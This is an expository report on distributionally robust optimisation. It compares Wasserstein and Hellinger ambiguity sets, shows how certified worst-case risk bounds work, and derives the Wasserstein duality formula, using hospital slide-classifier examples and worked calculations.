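# Distributionally robust optimisation with Wasserstein and Hellinger ambiguity sets, and its certified performance bounds

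## What does a worst-case guarantee over distributions promise?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a branch of optimisation and statistics for making decisions whose results depend on chance when the probabilities are not known exactly. The decision-maker specifies a set of plausible probability distributions and ranks each decision by its worst average result over the set. In machine learning, the decision is the choice of model, and the uncertain distribution is the one that will generate the data the model receives after training. The same mathematics can also prove an upper bound on an existing model's average loss across every distribution in the set. Much recent work defines the set by distance from a known distribution. The Wasserstein distance measures how far data have moved, and the Hellinger distance measures how much their frequencies have changed.

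### A test score belongs to one distribution

Write $z$ for a data point (usually an input with its correct label), $\theta$ for the parameters of a model, and $\ell(\theta; z)$ for the loss, a number that is larger when the model's answer is worse. If data come from a distribution $P$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta; Z)],$$

the average loss over endless draws from $P$. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is simply the error rate. Nobody observes $P$ itself, so ordinary training minimises the average loss over a finite sample, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(\theta; z_i)$. This is empirical risk minimisation. A fresh sample from the same $P$, the test set, then gives a fair estimate of the expected loss under $P$.

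Suppose a classifier that looks for tumours on tissue slides has a 5% error rate at hospital A. It errs on 2% of pale slides and 32% of dark ones, and 90% of hospital A's slides are pale, which gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. Hospital B uses a stronger stain, so only 40% of its slides are pale, and the error rate there is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 32% = 20%. The classifier's error on each kind of slide is the same at both hospitals, but the overall rate is four times higher at hospital B because the weights in the average changed. Hospital B might also use a different scanner that alters the colour of every slide a little. Then the 2% and 32% would no longer apply, because hospital A never produced such images.

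Real hospitals differ in similar ways. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes a task built from small patches of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. The training and test patches come from different hospitals, because differences in how hospitals collect and process data can lower a model's accuracy at a new one.

An earlier study of chest X-rays suggests a mechanism. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on pooled images from two hospital systems and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays at one training site and 1.2% at the other, and a network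 could identify the site from the image more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test data. So a good part of the internal score could have come from recognising the hospital, which would not help detect pneumonia at the third system.

The loss is not always large. Zech and colleagues found a significant drop in only three of their five comparisons. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) reviewed six studies and found a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. But in one of the six, on neck fractures, specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears) fell from 94% to 70%. A hospital also can't protect itself just by picking the model with the best test score. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026),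 two standard networks for detecting a collapsed lung swapped ranks when they were evaluated on another dataset. A performance figure that holds for the new hospital would be useful before anyone deploys the model there.

### The worst-case problem

DRO produces such a number by widening the question. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the ambiguity set, a set of distributions around a reference distribution $P$. The problem is

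$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; Z)].$$

The supremum is the smallest number that the risk of the model $\theta$ does not exceed under any $Q$ in the set, and it is the model's worst-case risk. It is as if an adversary saw the finished model and then picked the hospital, whose distribution must lie in the set. The designer chooses $\theta$ knowing this.

The strength of the guarantee depends on which distributions $\mathcal{U}$ contains. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only $P$, the problem is ordinary training again. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution on the possible data, the adversary can put all the probability on the single worst data point, and a classifier that errs on even one possible slide has a worst-case error rate of 100%. This second case is classical robust optimisation, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally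 Robust Optimization*, describe as potentially too conservative for practical use. In DRO, $\mathcal{U}$ lies between these extremes, and a radius around $P$ determines its size.

### Two distances

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is defined using couplings. A coupling is a joint distribution of two variables whose marginal distributions are $P$ and $Q$. Kuhn and colleagues compare $P$ and $Q$ to two piles of sand, and a coupling to a plan for reshaping one pile into the other, which specifies how much sand to move from each place in the first pile to each place in the second.

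Take the slides again and record only how dark the stain is, with 0 for pale and 1 for dark. Hospital A has mass 0.9 at 0 and 0.1 at 1, and hospital B has 0.4 at 0 and 0.6 at 1. One coupling leaves 0.4 where it is at 0, carries 0.5 from 0 to 1, and leaves the 0.1 already at 1. Its cost is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Another coupling pairs slides from the two hospitals at random. It carries 0.54 from 0 to 1 and a pointless 0.04 back the other way, for a cost of 0.58. No plan costs less than 0.5, because hospital B has 0.5 more mass at 1 and that mass must come from somewhere. The first-order Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.5. For a general order $p$, with $d$ the distance between data points and $\Gamma(P,Q)$ the set of couplings,

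$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_{\gamma \in \Gamma(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[d(Z,Z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ the example gives √0.5, or about 0.71. Some papers on neural networks use the squared distance without taking the root, so their radius is an average squared distance (here 0.5). This report writes ε for a first-order radius and $r$ for an average squared distance.

The Hellinger distance involves no movement. It compares the two densities $p$ and $q$ at each point, after taking square roots:

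$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\int \big(\sqrt{p(z)} - \sqrt{q(z)}\big)^2\,dz}.$$

For data with finitely many values, the integral becomes a sum and the formula simplifies to $H^2 = 1 - \sum_z \sqrt{p(z)q(z)}$. For the two hospitals, the sum is √(0.9 × 0.4) + √(0.1 × 0.6) = 0.845, so $H^2$ is 0.155 and $H$ is about 0.39. $H$ ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. We write ρ for a Hellinger radius.

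The two distances can disagree completely. Suppose the only difference at hospital B is the scanner, which adds 0.01 to the darkness of every slide. The Wasserstein distance is then 0.01, which is tiny. The Hellinger distance is 1, the maximum, because no value that occurs at one hospital occurs at the other. Now go back to the change in proportions and measure darkness on a scale from 0 to 10. The Wasserstein distance rises from 0.5 to 5 and the Hellinger distance stays at 0.39. A Wasserstein radius means nothing until one knows how the author measured distance between two data points, while a Hellinger radius needs no such choice. (Inequalities do connect the two when the data lie in a bounded region.)

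### The certificate is an "if"

A certificate is a proved bound on the worst-case risk of one given model. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, write it as an implication:

$$\text{for every } Q:\quad \mathrm{dist}(Q,P) \le \rho \ \Longrightarrow\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; Z)] \le C(\rho, P).$$

Their own bound uses the Hellinger distance and needs only the mean and variance of the loss under $P$, an upper limit on the loss, and the radius. For the classifier with 5% error and a radius of 0.2, the bound is about 24%, so the certificate would guarantee an error rate of at most 24% at any hospital within Hellinger distance 0.2 of hospital A.

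If pale slides look the same at both hospitals, and dark ones do too, hospital B's distance from A is 0.39. This is outside the radius, so the certificate does not cover B. The actual error rate there is 20%, which is below the certified 24%, but the certificate did not guarantee this. Someone who had foreseen a shift of 0.39 could have asked for a certificate at that radius. The bound would then have been valid for B, but at about 50% it would have been two and a half times the actual error rate, because it has to cover the most damaging shift of that size and B's shift is much less damaging. As the radius grows, the bound rises towards 100%, where it is vacuous because it holds for any classifier.

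In practice, the weak point is the premise that hospital B lies within the radius. Proving the implication requires only the model and data from hospital A, but hospital A's data cannot show whether the premise is true. A large enough set of labelled slides from B could show this, but it would also let the hospital measure the error rate directly, without a certificate. "Certified" is shorthand for "certified up to this distance, in this metric, from this reference distribution", and a certificate that omits any of those is not usable.

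### Training and certifying are different jobs

The worst-case problem has an outer part, the choice of $\theta$, and an inner part, the supremum. Training involves both, while certification fixes $\theta$ and bounds the supremum from above.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, both train and certify neural networks using Wasserstein sets. During training, their algorithm draws an example, searches for an altered version whose loss is high after subtracting a penalty for its distance from the original, and updates $\theta$ on the altered version. A separate theorem gives an upper bound on the trained network's worst-case risk. Weber and colleagues only certify. They treat the network as a black box, so their bound applies regardless of how the network was trained.

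Training and certification also tolerate different mistakes. If the search for a bad distribution is imprecise, training still works to some extent, but the model ends up less robust than it might have been. A certificate needs an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and a search yields only a lower bound, because the loss under any particular distribution it finds is at or below the supremum. An engineer who attacks a model for a week and finds no shift that raises its error above 15% has not proved that no such shift exists. Finding the true worst case can also be very hard. Sinha and colleagues prove that the inner search is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common unit with a kink in its response, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Robust training by itself is therefore no evidence of a good certificate, and an ordinary model may have one.

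### One input or a whole population

In work on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model), the goal is often a guarantee that no alteration smaller than δ changes the model's answer on a single slide. A distributional guarantee instead bounds an average over a population, and the adversary may distribute the allowed change unevenly across that population.

Suppose there are 100 slides and the adversary has a budget of 1 for the average squared distance moved. It can move every slide by a distance of 1, or move one slide by 10 and leave the other 99 alone, since 10² / 100 = 1. The Wasserstein ball contains both outcomes. Sinha and colleagues use this to relate the two guarantees. If each test input may move at a transport cost of at most $r$, the average of the worst losses is no greater than the worst-case risk over the Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ around the test set.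 An upper bound on that worst-case risk is therefore also an upper bound on the average of the worst losses.

A guarantee over distributions limits average error, so it doesn't protect a particular patient. Even if the average error is at most 10%, the model can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up no more than a tenth of the population. A per-input guarantee does protect individual slides, but only those that somebody has checked and their near neighbours, and hospital B's slides may be neither. This comparison doesn't apply to the Hellinger distance, because no input moves.

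### From Scarf's inventory to neural networks

Kuhn and colleagues trace the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 RAND study, *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, on how many items a shopkeeper should buy before demand is known. Scarf assumed that the buyer knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand, and derived a short formula for the order with the highest worst-case expected profit across all distributions with those two values. If demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 20, each item costs 2 and sells for 10, and unsold items are worthless, the buyer should order 115. The order exceeds the mean because a missed sale loses 8 and an unsold item only 2.

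For decades, most ambiguity sets followed Scarf's pattern of fixing means, variances or other moments. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so such a set still includes implausible distributions however much data the analyst has collected. A ball around a reference distribution avoids this problem because the analyst can shrink its radius as data accumulate.

Georg Pflug and David Wozabal studied the first transport-based balls in 2007, for choosing investment portfolios, assuming the data take only finitely many values. In 2013 Aharon Ben-Tal and co-authors developed balls based on f-divergences, the family of ratio-based measures that includes the squared Hellinger distance. When the reference is a finite sample, their adversary can only reweight the observations, and the inner problem becomes a finite convex programme that standard software can solve. Peyman Mohajerin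 Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn (2018) also obtained finite convex programmes for Wasserstein balls with continuous data, where the adversary can use values outside the sample too.

These exact solutions require the loss to have a convenient shape, which a neural network's loss does not have. In 2017, Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by penalising the adversary for each unit of movement instead of fixing a radius in advance. They tested the method on small problems, including MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When Weber and colleagues surveyed certified methods in 2022, MNIST was still the largest dataset they listed for any earlier method. They applied their own Hellinger certificates to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

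## How do the Wasserstein and Hellinger distances measure a shift, and when does one bound the other?

Stretching the darkness scale did not change the Hellinger distance between the two hospitals, and neither does any other reversible conversion applied to both. If both hospitals converted every pixel to a logarithmic scale, for example, the ratio of the two densities would stay the same for every slide. The Wasserstein distance would change, because a logarithmic scale stretches some gaps between slides and shrinks others.

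One extreme way to measure the gaps puts any two different data points at distance 1. A transport plan then costs the share of the mass that it moves at all, however far, and the cheapest plan gives the total variation distance. Total variation is the natural bridge between the other two distances, because it has both a formula in densities and a description in couplings:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = \tfrac12\int |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz = \inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)} \gamma(Z\neq Z').$$

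The set $A$ of points where $p$ exceeds $q$ attains the supremum. Any plan must move at least $P(A)-Q(A)$ of the mass out of $A$. Carnegie Mellon University's *Statistical OT Lecture 2* constructs a plan that moves exactly this much. The plan leaves the overlap (the smaller of the two densities at each point) in place and moves the surplus of $P$ to the points where $Q$ has more. At the two hospitals, where 90% and 40% of slides are pale, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the total variation distance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

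### Hellinger distance and total variation

For any two distributions,

$$H^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{TV} \;\le\; H\sqrt{2-H^2}.$$

Both inequalities come from the factorisation $|p-q| = |\sqrt p-\sqrt q|\,(\sqrt p+\sqrt q)$. The second factor is at least as large as the first, so $|p-q| \ge (\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$, and integrating and halving gives the left-hand inequality. De Ponti and Farinelli (2021), in *Indeterminacy estimates, eigenfunctions and lower bounds on Wasserstein distances*, derive it in the same way. For the right-hand inequality, apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the product:

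$$\mathrm{TV} \le \tfrac12\Big(\int(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\int(\sqrt p+\sqrt q)^2\Big)^{1/2} = \tfrac12\sqrt{2H^2}\,\sqrt{4-2H^2} = H\sqrt{2-H^2}.$$

The first integral is $2H^2$ by definition. The second is $2 + 2\int\sqrt{pq} = 4 - 2H^2$, because $\int\sqrt{pq} = 1-H^2$. For the two hospitals, the inequalities are 0.155 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.535.

Neither bound in $H^2 \le \mathrm{TV} \le H\sqrt{2-H^2}$ can be improved without further assumptions. Suppose $P$ is spread equally over points $a$ and $b$, and $Q$ equally over $a$ and $c$. Then $H^2$ and TV are both 0.5, so the lower bound is attained. The upper bound is attained when $P$ gives two points probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and $Q$ swaps them, since TV and $H\sqrt{2-H^2}$ are then both 0.8, while $H^2$ is 0.4. For small shifts, the bounds allow a wide range of Hellinger distances. A total variation distance of 0.01 is compatible with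 any Hellinger distance from about 0.007 to 0.1.

Many papers use the simpler upper bound $\sqrt2\,H$ on total variation distance. It is uninformative once $H$ is above 0.71, because it then exceeds 1, the largest value total variation can take. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, cite this bound to extend their certificates from Hellinger distance to total variation. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, a review of ten such measures, give the same inequality on a different scale. They leave the factor ½ out of the definition of Hellinger distance, so theirs runs from 0 to √2. Other papers double the total variation distance. Anyone who copies a radius from one paper into another therefore has to check that both define the distance the same way.

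Converting a radius from one distance to another can also loosen the bound even when the scaling is right, so it is better to use a bound made for the distance one knows. For the slide classifier with 5% error, the bound of Weber and colleagues gave 24% at a Hellinger radius of 0.2. Suppose an engineer knows only that the total variation distance is at most 0.04. Then $H$ is at most √0.04 = 0.2, and the 24% certificate applies. But an error rate is the probability of an event, so a total variation distance of 0.04 can raise it by at most 4 percentage points, to 9%. If the engineer instead knows only that the Hellinger distance is at most 0.2, the total variation distance could be as large as 0.28, and converting to it gives an error bound of 33%, compared with 24% from the direct Hellinger bound.

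### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Let $D$ be the diameter of the data space, the greatest distance between any two data points. Then

$$W_1(P,Q) \le D\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The plan that leaves the overlap in place moves a share TV of the mass, and none of it travels further than $D$. Gibbs and Su prove the inequality with this coupling argument. For order $p$ the same plan costs at most $D^p$ per unit of mass moved, so $W_p^p \le D^p\,\mathrm{TV}$. Together with the bound on total variation this gives

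$$W_p(P,Q) \le D\,\big(H\sqrt{2-H^2}\big)^{1/p}.$$

On a bounded space, a small Hellinger distance implies a small Wasserstein distance. The guarantee is weaker for higher orders because the bound on $W_p$ involves a $p$-th root. With $H = 0.01$, $W_1$ is at most $0.014D$, but $W_2$ may be as large as $0.12D$.

The diameter makes this bound very loose for images. Take greyscale images of 100 × 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The Euclidean distance between an all-black image and an all-white one is √10,000 = 100. A Hellinger distance of 0.1 then guarantees only that $W_1$ is at most about 14. A $W_1$ distance of 14 is enough to change every pixel of every image by 0.14, a seventh of the full range, so the bound cannot rule out visible changes.

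If the data space is unbounded, no bound of this kind exists at all. Let $P$ put all its mass at one point, and let $Q$ move 1% of it to new points at distance $D$. Every plan has to carry that 1% the whole way, so $W_1$ = 0.01$D$, which grows without limit as $D$ grows. The Hellinger distance doesn't depend on $D$:

$$H = \sqrt{1-\sqrt{0.99}} \approx 0.07.$$

A small Hellinger distance does not guarantee a small Wasserstein distance. If one in a hundred of a hospital's records had a misplaced decimal point, the Hellinger distance could be small and the Wasserstein distance large. Weber and colleagues use the formula $H = \sqrt{1-\sqrt\gamma}$ for a mixture that keeps a share $\gamma$ of the original distribution and fills the rest with data that never occurred in it (in their experiment, handwritten digits with the colours swapped). Gibbs and Su give a sequence from the mathematician Richard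 Dudley that moves a share $1/n$ of the mass to distance $n$, so $W_1$ equals 1 for every $n$ while the Hellinger distance falls to zero.

Weighting each change in density by its distance from a fixed origin repairs the bound. The surplus mass can always move through the origin, so $W_1 \le \int |z|\,|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$. *Rate estimates for weighted total variation norm in terms of Wasserstein distances* (Ivkovic and Rásonyi, 2025) quotes a version for every order. In the example with 1% of the mass, taking the starting point as the origin, the integral is 0.01$D$, which equals $W_1$. But this bound requires knowing how far the altered mass lies from the origin, and a Hellinger radius gives no information about that distance.

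### A tiny movement can have the maximum Hellinger distance

A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee a small Hellinger distance, even on a bounded space. The scanner that darkened every slide by 0.01 was one example, and the shift can be arbitrarily small. If $P$ has all its mass at 0 and $Q$ has all its mass at 0.000001, the Wasserstein distance is 0.000001, but the Hellinger and total variation distances are both 1.

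Less artificial distributions than point masses behave in the same way. One example is the number of heads in $n$ coin tosses, standardised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. As $n$ grows, the Wasserstein distance between its distribution and the standard normal falls to zero. But as Gibbs and Su point out, the total variation distance is 1 for every $n$, because the standardised count has only $n+1$ possible values and the normal distribution gives that set probability zero.

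A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee a small Hellinger distance, even when both distributions have smooth densities. One example is the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and the density $1+\sin(2\pi m x)$ on the same interval, which has $m$ alternating pairs of dense and sparse stripes. On a line, $W_1$ is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which here is $1/(2\pi m)$. It shrinks as $m$ grows because mass only has to move to the neighbouring stripe, and the stripes get narrower. With a thousand pairs of stripes, $W_1$ is 0.00016. The total variation distance is $1/\pi$, or 0.32, and the Hellinger distance is also about 0.32, whatever the value of $m$.

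The same difference appears when two transformations are applied to one source distribution. Zech and Marzouk (2021), in *Sparse approximation of triangular transports. Part I*, study this for analytic densities on a cube. If the transformations are uniformly close, the resulting distributions are close in Wasserstein distance. For Hellinger distance and total variation, their result also requires the first derivatives to be close. The striped example shows why the derivatives matter. A transformation that turns the uniform distribution into the striped one need not move any point by more than $1/m$, but its slope has to vary from ½ upwards without limit, because it has to concentrate mass in some places and spread it out in others.

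### When a small Wasserstein distance does bound the Hellinger distance

In the counterexamples, moving mass a very short distance changes the densities by a large amount. A converse needs an assumption that rules this out.

If the data space is finite, there is a smallest distance $d_{\min}$ between two different points, and any mass that moves has to travel at least that far. Gibbs and Su conclude that $d_{\min}\cdot\mathrm{TV} \le W_1$, and therefore

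$$H^2 \le \mathrm{TV} \le \frac{W_1}{d_{\min}}.$$

If every pair of different class labels is at distance 1, the minimum spacing $d_{\min}$ equals the diameter and $W_1$ is the total variation distance. Digital images also form a finite space, but the condition is of little use there. With 256 grey levels between 0 and 1, the two closest images differ by one level in one pixel, so $d_{\min}$ is 1/255. The inequality is then vacuous unless $W_1$ is below 1/255, or about 0.004, which means that images move on average by less than one grey level in one pixel.

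For continuous data, the condition is that neither density may vary too quickly. Acciaio, Hou and Pammer (2025), in *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones*, assume that both densities, $f$ and $g$, have derivatives up to order $k$ with finite integrals of their absolute values. On a bounded region, a step in their argument gives

$$\mathrm{TV} \le C\,\big(\|f\|_{k,1}+\|g\|_{k,1}\big)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}\; W_1^{\frac{k}{k+1}},$$

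where $\|f\|_{k,1}$ adds up those integrals for $f$ and all its derivatives up to order $k$. They credit Minwoo Chae and Stephen Walker with an earlier sharp bound of this type. With one derivative, TV is at most a constant times $\sqrt{W_1}$. The stripes are consistent with this, although each striped density is perfectly smooth: the integral of the absolute slope is $4m$, and it grows exactly as fast as $W_1$ shrinks.

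Kosov and Zhukova (2026), in *Estimates of the total variation distance between laws of Sobolev mappings*, work with a weaker condition that doesn't require a whole derivative. Let $\sigma_P(t)$ measure how much $P$ changes when someone slides the whole distribution along by up to $t$. Up to a constant factor, it is the largest total variation distance between $P$ and such a translated copy. For data on a line, the inequality they use implies

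$$\mathrm{TV} \le 3\max\{\sigma_P(t),\sigma_Q(t)\} + \frac{W_1}{2t}\qquad\text{for every } 0<t\le 1.$$

Suppose $\sigma_P(t)$ and $\sigma_Q(t)$ are both at most $Ct^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For $W_1 \le 1$, choosing $t = W_1^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ makes both terms proportional to $W_1^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$, so $\mathrm{TV} \le (3C+\tfrac12)\,W_1^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. When $\alpha = 1$, the bound is again proportional to $\sqrt{W_1}$.

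The bound on the Hellinger distance is weaker than the one on total variation, because $H \le \sqrt{\mathrm{TV}}$ adds another square root. If $W_1$ is 0.0001, then up to constants TV is at most 0.01 and $H$ at most 0.1. Smoother densities allow stronger bounds. Ivkovic and Rásonyi consider densities that have bounded derivatives of every order and decay faster than any power of distance. For these, even the weighted total variation distance is at most a constant times $W_q^{1-\eta}$, for any order $q$ above 1 and any $\eta$ between 0 and 1. They leave open whether the result also holds for $W_1$.

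All these conditions apply to both distributions. In DRO that is awkward, because an analyst may be willing to assume a smooth reference distribution, but the adversary picks the other one and has no reason to pick a smooth one. (Adding random noise to both distributions imposes the smoothness by force, and De Ponti and Farinelli rely on an inequality between the Wasserstein distance before such smoothing and the Hellinger distance after it.)

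### A shifted Gaussian

Let $P$ be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $Q$ be a Gaussian with mean $\delta$ and the same variance. Shifting every point by $\delta$ turns $P$ into $Q$, and each point moves a distance $|\delta|$. No transport plan has a smaller average distance, because the average distance moved is at least the distance between the means. So $W_1 = |\delta|$, and the same reasoning gives $W_p = |\delta|$ for every order $p$.

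For the Hellinger distance, multiply the two densities, take the square root and complete the square in the exponent:

$$\int\sqrt{pq}\,dx = \int \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\Big(-\frac{x^2+(x-\delta)^2}{4\sigma^2}\Big)dx = e^{-\delta^2/8\sigma^2}\int\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\,e^{-(x-\delta/2)^2/2\sigma^2}dx.$$

The last integral is 1, since its integrand is a Gaussian density centred halfway between the two means. Hence

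$$H^2 = 1-e^{-\delta^2/8\sigma^2}.$$

With δ = σ = 1, $H$ is about 0.34. $H$ depends only on the ratio δ/σ, so the same shift δ gives an $H$ near zero when the distribution is wide and near its maximum when the distribution is narrow.

The Hellinger distance also depends on the number of dimensions. Gibbs and Su note that for data with independent components, $1-H^2$ is the product of its values for each component. Suppose each pixel of a 100 × 100 image varied independently with standard deviation 1, and a new scanner added 0.1 to every pixel. For one pixel, $H$ would be 0.035. For the whole image, $1-H^2$ would be $e^{-12.5}$, about four in a million, so $H$ would be almost 1. Real pixels are far from independent, which weakens the effect, but a faint change across a whole image can still bring $H$ close to its maximum of 1.

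### What follows for ambiguity sets

Every shift in this table has a first-order Wasserstein distance of 1. In the last two rows, all the mass starts at one point.

| Shift | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | TV | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with σ = 10, moved by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Gaussian with σ = 1, moved by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Gaussian with σ = 0.1, moved by 1 | 1 | 1 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
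| 1% of the mass moved by 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| 0.1% of the mass moved by 1,000 | 1 | 32 | 0.001 | 0.022 |

There is no fixed conversion between Wasserstein and Hellinger radii. The shifts in the table that fall within a Wasserstein radius of 1 have Hellinger distances from 0.02 to nearly 1, and a longer table would show a wider range. The order of the Wasserstein distance also matters. A ball of radius 1 in $W_2$ includes the three Gaussian shifts and excludes the other two.

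In general, neither kind of ball contains the other. Rounding every value of a continuous distribution to the nearest thousandth moves no value by more than 0.0005, but the rounded distribution is at Hellinger distance 1 from the original. Every Wasserstein ball around a continuous distribution contains such a rounded copy if the grid is fine enough, so no Hellinger ball with a radius below 1 can contain the Wasserstein ball. Conversely, on an unbounded space, every Hellinger ball of positive radius contains distributions with a small amount of probability mass moved arbitrarily far away, so no Wasserstein ball can contain the whole Hellinger ball.

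On a space of diameter $D$, the Hellinger ball of radius $\rho$ lies inside the first-order Wasserstein ball of radius $D\rho\sqrt{2-\rho^2}$, so a certificate for the Wasserstein ball also holds for the Hellinger ball. The reverse inclusion does not hold in general. For the 100 × 100 images, covering a Hellinger radius of 0.1 this way means certifying against an average movement of 14, which includes a huge number of shifts outside the Hellinger ball.

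One can convert exactly between the two distances after fixing a family of shifts. For a Gaussian translated by $\delta$, $|\delta| = \sigma\sqrt{-8\ln(1-H^2)}$. Weber and colleagues use a correspondence of this kind to compare their Hellinger certificate with two Wasserstein certificates on synthetic data, where the only shift adds a fixed vector to every input. Both distances then depend on the length of that vector, so all the certificates can be plotted on one axis. Each certificate also covers many shifts outside this family, and these shifts differ between certificates. The comparison therefore shows which bound is tighter for translations of that particular distribution, but it can't rank the methods for other kinds of shift.

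The two distances also control different losses. In the formulas given by Gibbs and Su, $W_1$ is the largest difference in expected value between $P$ and $Q$ for any function with Lipschitz constant 1. Total variation is the largest such difference for any function with values between 0 and 1, however abruptly it jumps. A classifier's error is a function of the second kind, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. If every slide lies just on the correct side, a movement of one millionth can raise the error rate from 0 to 100%, so a small Wasserstein distance doesn't limit the error rate. Squared error has no upper limit, so moving 1% of the data far enough away can make its average arbitrarily large while the Hellinger distance stays at 0.07. Hellinger certificates therefore require a limit on the size of the loss, and Wasserstein certificates require a limit on how fast it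 changes.

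## How is the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball calculated?

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so we can't find the worst-case risk by checking each one. The standard method replaces the limit on how far an adversary can move the data in total with a penalty per unit of movement. The adversary's best destination for one data point then no longer depends on where the others go, so the search over distributions splits into a separate search for each data point, plus a search for the right penalty.

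### From a budget to a price

Fix a model and write $\ell(z)$ for its loss at the data point $z$. Let $c(z_0,z)$ be the cost of moving a data point from $z_0$ to $z$, for example the distance or its square. Staying put costs nothing. The ball of radius $r$ around $P$ contains every distribution $Q$ that some coupling reaches from $P$ at an average cost of at most $r$. For a price $\gamma \ge 0$, define

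$$\varphi_\gamma(z_0) = \sup_{z}\,\{\ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z_0,z)\}.$$

This is the most the adversary can get out of a data point at $z_0$ after paying for the move. It is at least $\ell(z_0)$, because the adversary can always leave the point alone. The duality theorem states that

$$\sup_{Q \text{ in the ball}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] \;=\; \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\,\big\{\gamma r + \mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\gamma(Z)]\big\}.$$

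The left side ranges over all distributions in the ball. The right side involves only the reference distribution and one number.

Half of the theorem, that the right side is at least as large as the left, has a short proof. Take any $Q$ in the ball and any $\gamma \ge 0$. Let $\pi$ be a coupling of $Z$, drawn from $P$, and $Z'$, drawn from $Q$, with an average cost of at most $r$. Subtracting the cost of the moves and adding it back gives

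$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z')] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(Z') - \gamma c(Z,Z')\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(Z,Z')] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\gamma(Z)] + \gamma r.$$

The first term is at most $\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\gamma(Z)]$ because $\varphi_\gamma(Z)$ is the supremum over all destinations and $Z'$ is one of them. The second is at most $\gamma r$ because the coupling's transport cost is at most $r$. This holds for every $Q$ in the ball, so the worst-case risk satisfies the same inequality.

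The argument works for every $\gamma$, so every $\gamma$ gives a valid upper bound, although a poorly chosen $\gamma$ makes the bound looser.

### Squared loss, worked through

Let the data be real numbers, with loss $z^2$ and cost $(z-z_0)^2$. To find $\varphi_\gamma(z_0)$, maximise $z^2 - \gamma(z-z_0)^2$ over $z$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the loss grows faster than the cost and the supremum is infinite. If $\gamma$ is above 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

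$$z = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\,z_0, \qquad \varphi_\gamma(z_0) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\,z_0^2.$$

The bound is therefore $\gamma r + \frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\mathbb{E}_P[Z^2]$. It is smallest at $\gamma = 1+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[Z^2]/r}$, where it equals

$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[Z^2]}+\sqrt r\Big)^2.$$

With $\mathbb{E}_P[Z^2] = 1$ and $r = 0.04$, the optimal dual multiplier is 6 and the bound is 1.2² = 1.44. The adversary multiplies every data point by 6/5. This makes the average squared movement 0.2² = 0.04, which is the full budget, and the average loss 1.44, so the bound is exact. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, obtain a formula of the same form for the worst-case variance of an investment portfolio.

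If the engineer had picked $\gamma = 11$, the bound would be 11 × 0.04 + 1.1 = 1.54, which is valid but 0.10 too high. With this $\gamma$, the adversary multiplies every point by only 1.1, so the average squared movement is 0.01. The bound would be exact if the squared radius were 0.01 instead of 0.04.

| Radius $r$ | Bound with γ = 11 | Bound with γ = 6 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.21 |
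| 0.04 | 1.54 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.09 | 2.09 | 1.74 | 1.69 |

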